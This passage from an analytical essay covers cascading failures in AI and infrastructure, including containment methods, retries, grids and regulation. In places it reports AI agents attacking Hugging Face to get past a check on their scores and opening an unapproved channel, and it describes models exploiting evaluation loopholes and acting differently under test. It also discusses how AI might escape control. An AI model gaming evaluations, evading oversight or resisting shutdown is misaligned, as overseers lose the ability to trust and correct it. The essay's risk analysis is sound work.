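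A list of suppliers could also make AI systems look simpler than they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a large general-purpose model may look like one component but combines a vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions. If so, the interactions that worried Perrow still exist, but a diagram of the system no longer shows them.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the experts' view that more autonomous agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. This is plausible, since ordinary trading programs already acted faster than people could respond in the Flash Crash. The Hugging Face incident is more ambiguous, because OpenAI's staff had seen a warning sign two weeks before the attack but misjudged it. Records of AI incidents could refute this view if they showed that someone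 usually had the time and the means to intervene. If people had the time but did not notice the problem, as in Ohio in 2003, better alarms would help more than slower systems.

The premise about testing has the best support. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the same review, adds that current techniques reduce agents' failure rates, but not enough for high-stakes uses. Tests also cover far fewer requests than real use, so they miss rare failures. A developer could weaken this premise by publishing forecasts of rare failures before release and showing that the forecasts were accurate for several models in a row.

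*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry from models to the companies that build them. It compares AI development with the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters, and concludes that an organization can complete all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. This is closer to Hopkins's explanation than to Perrow's, and more hopeful, since managers can change an organization. But three disasters can't show how often companies with similar habits avoid one. Perrow likewise criticized accident investigators for blaming certain conditions without looking at plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

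### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

These premises leave open what an AI failure would look like. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They compared the second possibility to industrial accidents. To separate the two, they gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

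error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time is right on average, so its error of 4 is all variance. A third model that answers 10 half the time and 14 half the time averages 12, and its error of 8 comes equally from bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

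The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but clearly less consistent. Sonnet 4 gave a different response on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

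Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

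These results don't directly support the claim that AI failures will be joint failures, and may count against it. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model answer the same set of questions, each with an error rate of 1 percent. If the errors are all variance, about ten copies fail on each question. If they are all bias, every copy fails on about 1 question in 100 and none fail on the rest. Simple redundancy handles inconsistent errors well. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change.

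Averaging over repeated attempts works for answers but usually not for actions, because an agent that has deleted a database can't go back and try again. Inconsistent models could therefore cause the small, scattered faults that begin the accidents Perrow describes. How far a fault spreads would depend on the surrounding system.

The researchers used tasks with clear right answers, but they expect bias to dominate when developers train a model toward a badly chosen goal, a case they did not test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a possible example, since many of them spent days in a fairly coherent effort to get past a supposed check on their scores. One incident can't settle which kind of failure will be more common, and the models in the paper are well behind the best ones of late 2026. But the incident suggests that developers can't safely plan for industrial accidents alone.

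### When AI would make joint failures rarer

Large cascading failures occur without AI. Ordinary problems with power lines, trees and alarms caused the blackouts of 2003, and Microsoft traced its 2026 outage to a defect in an ordinary software fix.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. The operators in Ohio and Pennsylvania made the same error 18 months apart because they had learned the same rule. Before 2008, lenders and insurers held the same belief about house prices without using common software. AI is therefore best compared with people who have similar training and read the same manuals.

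AI might also detect faults sooner. At Three Mile Island, the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind, and the operators turned off alarms because so many were sounding at once. A program that read every instrument continuously might have recognized a loss of coolant within minutes. But it would have received the same false signal about the relief valve as the operators did. The valve had also been leaking for weeks, so a high temperature in its drain pipe would have looked normal. Arnold and Toner imagine a similar weakness in a chemical plant whose AI controller outperforms the confused human operators for months. Then a storm damages the sensors, and the controller keeps reporting that it is safe to leave the vents open.

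Whether AI makes joint failures more frequent depends on two quantities, how often its systems fail and what share of their failures is common to all of them. Suppose 100 water utilities each have a serious control failure once in ten years under human operators, and 2 percent of those failures come from something that misleads every operator at once. AI controllers fail five times less often, but 10 percent of their failures affect every utility:

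| | Human operators | AI controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per utility | One in 10 years | One in 50 years |
| Share common to all utilities | 2% | 10% |
| Utility failures per year, all 100 together | 10 | 2 |
| All 100 fail at once | Once in 500 years | Once in 500 years |

In this example, AI prevents most failures, but joint failures remain as frequent as before. If half of the AI failures affected all utilities at once, a joint failure would occur once in 100 years. If the share were 2 percent, as it is for human operators, a joint failure would occur once in 2,500 years. AI therefore makes joint failures more frequent only if the share of failures that are joint grows by a larger factor than the overall failure rate falls.

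The argument that AI makes these accidents larger is more convincing than the argument that it makes them more frequent. If more utilities use the same controller, its failure affects more of them, however likely that failure is. Showing that AI makes accidents more frequent would require estimates of both frequency and size for people and for AI in the same job. The tests that show correlated errors among models don't provide those estimates.

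### From an outage to a global catastrophe

Even a very large joint failure would probably be a severe outage rather than a global catastrophe. A severe outage stops important services for hours or days until people restore them, while a global catastrophe would kill or permanently harm people on a scale that affects much of the world. The two differ in the kind of harm they do as well as in size. Microsoft's outage reached dozens of countries but was over in a day, while the 1984 gas release at a single plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by Perrow's figures.

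After Bhopal, Perrow asked why there had been only one such disaster, when hundreds of chemical plants had had the same potential for decades. He answered that a catastrophe also requires a large amount of toxic or explosive material, the right wind or a spark, a nearby population without warning or protection, and a poor emergency response. A chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were at the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but none was. That record is still compatible with a chance of disaster of up to about 16 percent per release.

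An outage would become a global catastrophe only if several other things also went wrong. It would have to spread across regions and industries and disable their backups. It would have to outlast supplies of water, food, fuel and medicine. Outside help would have to fail, which is unlikely while some regions are unaffected. And people would have to be unable to restart the systems, perhaps because the power grid and the communication network each needed the other to be running first.

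If each of these four steps had a 10 percent chance of following the one before, 1 severe outage in 10,000 would lead to all four. If each had a 50 percent chance, because a long power cut makes all the others more likely, it would be 1 in 16. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on links between the steps.

Some routes from fault to disaster are shorter because the failing system controls something that can kill directly. Arnold and Toner describe an imaginary US missile defense system that mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors without human approval. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. The first fault is no larger than one that might delay a robotaxi. It is so dangerous because the system can fire on its own and the commanders on the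 other side have little time to doubt their radar. People did doubt the false alarms of 1962. The premise about speed matters most here, since a few minutes of human hesitation may be the last safeguard.

Another route is for AI systems to escape human control, which would require them to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, the February 2026 review concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to pose that risk in full but were improving in relevant areas. Inside Privacy notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face five months after the review stopped when people cut them off. To cause a global catastrophe, such agents would have to keep operating after people tried to cut them off and have some means of harming people on a very large scale.

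## How cascades are contained, and what containment costs

Breaking one link in a cascade can keep a fault from becoming an outage, or an outage from becoming a catastrophe. Engineers have a remedy for each way failure spreads, but a remedy for one may do nothing about another or may make it worse.

| How the failure spreads | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves to parts that can't carry it | Spare capacity, or refusing some work | Idle equipment, or customers turned away |
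| Retries keep a service overloaded | Limits on retries, gradual return of traffic | Some requests fail that another try would have saved |
| Failure crosses from one region to the next | Isolated zones | Zones can't share spare capacity |
| Many machines have the same defect | Staged updates, different designs | Slower updates, more systems to maintain |
| Programs react to one another | Automatic pauses | Interrupted work, or a rush before the pause |
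| Robots lose their network | Reaching a safe place alone | Nobody can correct a mistake |

### Refusing some of the work

When one of the three servers, each carrying 70 units of work, fails, 210 units arrive at two servers that can together handle 200. The owner could have bought a fourth server, but a cheaper option is load shedding, in which the load balancer refuses the extra 10 units. About 5 percent of customers would get an error message, and the rest would notice nothing.

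Power grids do the same automatically. In August 2019, Britain lost two large power stations almost at once, and protective equipment cut off more than a million customers, about 5 percent of demand. The grid survived, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes. In Italy in 2003, automatic equipment also cut off customers, but not enough to make up for the lost imports. In Spain in 2025, cutting off customers could have made things worse by raising voltage that was already too high.

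### Limiting retries

Many online services consist of layers of programs that call one another, and retries multiply from layer to layer. If half of all attempts fail and a program tries each request up to four times, it makes an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts per request. Over three layers, the load can grow by a factor of 1.875³, or about 6.6.

*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) derives this limit, but in its simulations retries added at most 34 percent to the load, because full queues rejected requests. Even that increase was harmful. When 60 percent of requests failed at three of five layers, 55.4 percent of users' requests succeeded without retries, compared with 41.5 percent with the usual three retries. A retry budget, which allows fewer retries as failures increase, brought the success rate back up to 54.9 percent.

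The retry budget removed most of the harm, but it did slightly worse than no retries in all three simulated scenarios, so the simulation is not evidence that limited retries help. They clearly do help when requests are lost at random and the servers have spare capacity, so the aim is to stop retrying once the servers are overloaded. Few programmers seem to plan for that. Among 113 retry settings that Mehan and Saluja found in open-source projects, 31 percent had no delay between attempts, and only one randomized the delay to keep programs from retrying at the same time.

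Canceling abandoned requests is an alternative. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested it on a server running an AI language model. They sent requests at 60 percent of the server's capacity, raised the rate to 270 percent for 107 seconds, and then lowered it again. Without retries, the server recovered with all three models, taking eight to nine minutes with one of them. With up to three retries and no cancellation, it delivered none of the requests that arrived after the surge. Adding cancellation raised that to between 12 and 38 percent, but the server still did not recover during the test.

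Cancellation failed because each canceled request came back as a retry at the end of the queue. The retry was also about to time out by the time the server reached it. In detailed traces of one model, 79 to 85 percent of the server's work on incoming text went to requests that it later abandoned.

A retry budget restored service, but many requests from the surge still went unanswered. When an intermediate program attached each retry to the attempt already in progress instead of starting the work again, every request from the surge onward got an answer, though some were late. This method failed when attempts were canceled immediately, because the retries then had nothing to attach to. Waiting ten seconds before canceling solved the problem. The experiments used artificial traffic and a single processor, so the percentages may not carry over to a large service.

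*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) argues that although shedding load is the standard response to these failures, the real problem is scheduling, meaning how programs decide what to work on next. Attaching retries restored service without refusing any requests, which partly supports this argument. But the retry budget and limits on queue length also restored service, and they worked by refusing requests.

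Operators also need to restore traffic gradually after a service collapses. Microsoft did this in 2026 after waiting requests had knocked out the first servers to return, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Some customers have to wait while repaired servers are partly idle, which is hard to defend when customers are angry, but the service recovers sooner than it would if it collapsed again.

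### Walls between parts

Isolated zones keep an overload from spreading, but they need more equipment. If each server can carry 100 units, a single pool needs nine servers to carry 800 units and survive the loss of one. Dividing the same load equally among four zones takes 12 servers, because each zone needs its own spare. In return, losing two servers brings down at most one zone instead of the whole pool.

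Microsoft had barriers between units of its gateway, but they failed when needed. The company now plans smaller failure zones and separate blocks of gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026).

Grid operators can split a failing grid into islands, each of which must balance its own supply and demand. When Italy separated from the European grid in 2003, the rest of Europe kept its power, but Italy had too little generation to meet its demand and blacked out. To stay powered, an island needs enough generation of its own, or operators must quickly disconnect enough customers to make up the shortfall.

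Connections between networks can also help contain cascades, so complete isolation is rarely the best choice. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. A node that received too much load passed it all to its neighbors, as in a sandpile. Large cascades were fairly common when the networks had almost no links between them. Linking about 7.5 percent of nodes to the other network reduced the chance that a cascade would cover more than half of a given network by about 70 percent, because the other network usually absorbed the extra load. With still more links, the chance rose again, because load could return more easily and large cascades could spread from the other network.

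The largest cascades across the two networks combined grew with every added link, mainly because new links added capacity, and so more load that could topple. When Brummitt and colleagues moved existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades hardly grew.

The best number of links also depends on which network's losses are counted. In one simulation, the network with less capacity did best with links at about 5 percent of its nodes, while the one with more capacity did best at about 30 percent. The pattern was similar on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States. But the sandpile rule ignores how electricity flows, so the exact percentages don't show how many power lines to build.

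The cost of blackouts may be a reason to keep networks smaller. In AIP Publishing's summary of *Does size matter?*, the physicist David Newman says that blackouts covering a whole grid are very unlikely but can account for most of the total cost, partly because no neighboring utility is left to send crews. If he is right, a regulator might want fewer connections than each grid's owner would choose.

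### Staged updates and different designs

If a company installs an update on 1 percent of machines first, a defect that crashes every machine does a hundredth of the damage. Released this way, CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for such updates. But these updates help computers recognize new attacks, so delaying them by a day for 99 percent of customers leaves those customers without that protection for a day longer.

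Staging misses defects that stay dormant during the trial, as Microsoft's defect did. If a defect becomes active on 1 day in 100, a three-day trial has about a 3 percent chance of revealing it.

Using different designs protects against defects that testing misses, though less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students and graduates at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

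Microsoft had two gateway systems, which it called "independent and heterogeneous", according to ITPro. Microsoft Teams recovered earlier from Microsoft's outage because it could switch between them, but a switch between the systems had also helped to cause the outage.

### Pauses and safe stops

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash stopped fast-trading programs from reacting to one another, and prices then began to recover. But a pause can also speed up a fall if traders expect it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Trading closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Investors had probably hurried to sell before trading stopped. The regulator then suspended the rule.

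AI agents could have a similar safeguard that pauses a group when its members open an unapproved channel or send unusually many messages. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw such a channel and judged that the test could continue. An automatic pause would not have depended on that judgment. But automatic pauses would also stop harmless work after false alarms, and pausing an agent halfway through changing a database might leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish.

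A robot that loses its network must be able to stop somewhere safe without help, so it needs its maps, sensors and decision-making on board. San Francisco's blackout is only limited evidence of how well robotaxis could do this, because they could still contact their remote assistants.

Systems that shut down automatically also need to be restartable without a technician's visit. During Britain's 2019 power cut, some new commuter trains shut down because the grid's frequency was low, although the tracks still had power. Drivers couldn't restart all of them, so technicians had to travel to the stranded trains. The shutdowns were meant to protect the trains' electrical equipment, but they left passengers stuck long after the grid had recovered.

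### Can preventing small blackouts cause large ones?

Owners learn where a system is weak from its small failures. If power grids self-organize toward their limits, suppressing small blackouts removes a reason to upgrade. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* warns that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could make large ones more likely.

Suppose ten lines can each carry 100 units, and their average load is 80. Some are nearly full, and occasionally one overloads and blacks out a neighborhood. The owner then enlarges it, which keeps the average near 80 as demand grows. Now suppose operators get better at moving load away from a full line before it fails. Customers notice nothing, so the owner stops enlarging lines. If demand grows by 2 percent a year, the average passes 90 units after about six years. From then on, the loss of any one line can overload the other nine.

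In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues found that only some measures had such effects in a simulated grid that was upgraded over time. Other measures made blackouts of every size less frequent and left the ratio of large to small ones unchanged. That would be a clear improvement, even if blackout sizes still followed a power law.

*Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020) describes a later simulation of a measure without the side effect, in which customers had devices that postponed sudden bursts of demand until the grid was less busy. As long as the bursts were moderate, the devices kept blackouts about as rare as they were without any bursts. Medium-sized blackouts became slightly more common, but the largest did not. The devices moved demand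 to hours when lines had room, so the grid was no closer to its limits.

Carreras and colleagues note, however, that an earlier kind of device reduced small and medium disturbances in a grid's frequency but made large ones more likely, because many devices resumed their postponed tasks at about the same time.

Owners can also break the pattern by upgrading lines before they fail. Such preventive maintenance suppressed large blackouts in the model grid of *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality*. The pattern in my ten-line example also depends on the owner waiting for a blackout before spending money.

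Real blackout records can't yet show whether preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely. Hines and colleagues found that large American blackouts had not become rarer, which fits that warning but would also fit preventive measures that were too weak. A proper test would need grids where small blackouts had become rarer for a known reason, and a long enough record to count the large ones afterward. Until someone has done that, the warning is a good reason to measure spare capacity directly, but not to tolerate small blackouts.

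### Backups that nobody uses

A backup can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody relies on it until the main system stops. Suppose a standby generator develops a hidden defect once every five years on average. If technicians test it every month and repair what they find, it is defective less than 1 percent of the time. If they test it once a year, it is defective about 9 percent of the time. After ten years without a test, there is an 86 percent chance that it won't start.

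Software backups can go wrong in more ways, since the systems around them keep changing. A backup may hold an old password, have too little capacity for this year's traffic, or depend on the service it is meant to replace. Staff may also have forgotten how to switch to it. Some companies therefore keep all their sites in constant use and divide the work among them. But each site must keep enough spare capacity to take over another's share, and owners are tempted to use that capacity.

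In fault injection, engineers deliberately switch off a server, delay messages or cut a connection, then watch the effects, ready to undo the change. Netflix popularized the method with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random during working hours. These tests can reveal insufficient capacity, requests that are retried too often and alarms that nobody receives.

The result of the test depends on the load at the time. If the three servers carry only 40 units each at night, switching one off leaves the others with 60 each, and the system passes. At midday, with 70 units each, the same test would overload the other two and cause an outage. Engineers can instead send a growing share of traffic to one server until it slows down, and calculate the margin from the load it was carrying at that point.

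Fault injection also covers few combinations of conditions. Microsoft's gateway could have passed one test with a seventh of its servers missing and another with extra Teams traffic, because the defect appeared only when both occurred at peak demand. Engineers can use mathematical models to check more combinations than they could test. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) presents a method intended to calculate, much faster than load tests, which queue sizes, arrival rates and retry rules allow retries to keep a service down. But such a model would not have revealed the defect in Microsoft's gateway.

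Tests carry their own risk. At Three Mile Island, two valves left closed after a routine test blocked the backup water supply, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test. Testers should limit how much of the system a test can affect, and check afterward that everything is back to its normal setting.

### Choosing without a probability

Expected-cost reasoning compares the price of protection with the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a hospital could pay $50,000 a year for a separate records system that would save it $10 million in a long outage. The system is worth buying if the chance of such an outage is at least 0.5 percent a year. The hospital only has to judge whether the chance is that high, which is easier than estimating it exactly. But if plausible estimates range from 0.1 to 5 percent, the calculation could justify either choice.

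Barth and Schreft propose a "resilience principle" for financial crises that nobody can foresee. Under this principle, policies should adapt as circumstances change, cover everyone, and protect the system as a whole. They recommend buffers (reserves set aside beforehand), backstops (support provided in a crisis), and automatic stabilizers (measures that take effect without a new decision). None of these requires officials to predict crises better than banks do. The aim is to keep the system away from what they call the cliff, the point beyond which it is too damaged to function.

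Taleb likewise thinks that decisions should be about "getting out of trouble and ensuring survival", and that people confuse knowing about an event with being exposed to it. A company that can't estimate the chance of a cloud outage can still make sure an outage wouldn't bankrupt it. Survival deserves this priority because a business with good average profits can still go bankrupt. If it takes a 1 percent risk of bankruptcy every year, it has about a 39 percent chance of going bankrupt within 50 years, however profitable it is until then.

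Taleb goes too far when he claims there is little, if any, uncertainty about how to act on incomplete knowledge. If the hospital followed his advice, it would avoid depending completely on one records system, but it would still have to decide whether to prepare for one day without it or ten. Barth and Schreft's principle doesn't settle how large a buffer should be either, because a larger one is always safer and more expensive.

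The approaches work best together. The hospital could first decide what it must never lose, such as the ability to check patients' medication, and protect that without estimating how likely the loss is. It could then use expected cost to choose among protections against losses it would survive. The first step still takes money and judgment, but a tenfold error in the estimated frequency would do less harm.

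### When others bear the loss

A company that has estimated the risk correctly may still spend too little, because much of the damage falls on other people. Microsoft's outage, for example, disrupted hospitals, courts and police work, according to IBTimes Australia.

Suppose a provider has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $7 billion outage and would bear 5 percent of the loss itself. Dividing its system into smaller zones would halve that chance and cost $20 million a year. This would save society an average of $70 million a year but save the provider only $3.5 million, so the provider would lose money by doing it. Customers could in principle pay for the protection, but they can't easily see how close a provider is to its limits, and they may have only a few large suppliers to choose from.

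Protection can also be worth less when others neglect theirs. Barth and Schreft call financial resilience a "weaker-link public good". A bank gains less from its own reserves if the banks it deals with hold too little and may fail, so each bank has less reason to invest in resilience. They think governments can help because governments are large and can tax and regulate. But they observe that major financial laws usually follow a crisis and aim to prevent a repeat.

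Finance has the most specific duties. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch to backup systems. Firms must also consider how hard a technology supplier would be to replace before they rely on it for an important function. Regulators can inspect suppliers they designate as critical, including cloud companies.

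Since March 2025, British banks and insurers have had to show that they can keep disruption to important services within a set limit during severe but plausible events. Firms must assume that a disruption has happened, so they can't avoid the rule by arguing that one is unlikely.

Cloud companies have direct but more general duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires backups and plans for keeping services running. Several member states were still writing it into national law in 2025.

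The AI rules are less specific about containment. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Another provision of the Act lists backup plans as one way to make high-risk AI systems robust, but it had not taken effect by late 2026. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could comply with that law even if thousands of its customers depended on one model and had no backup.
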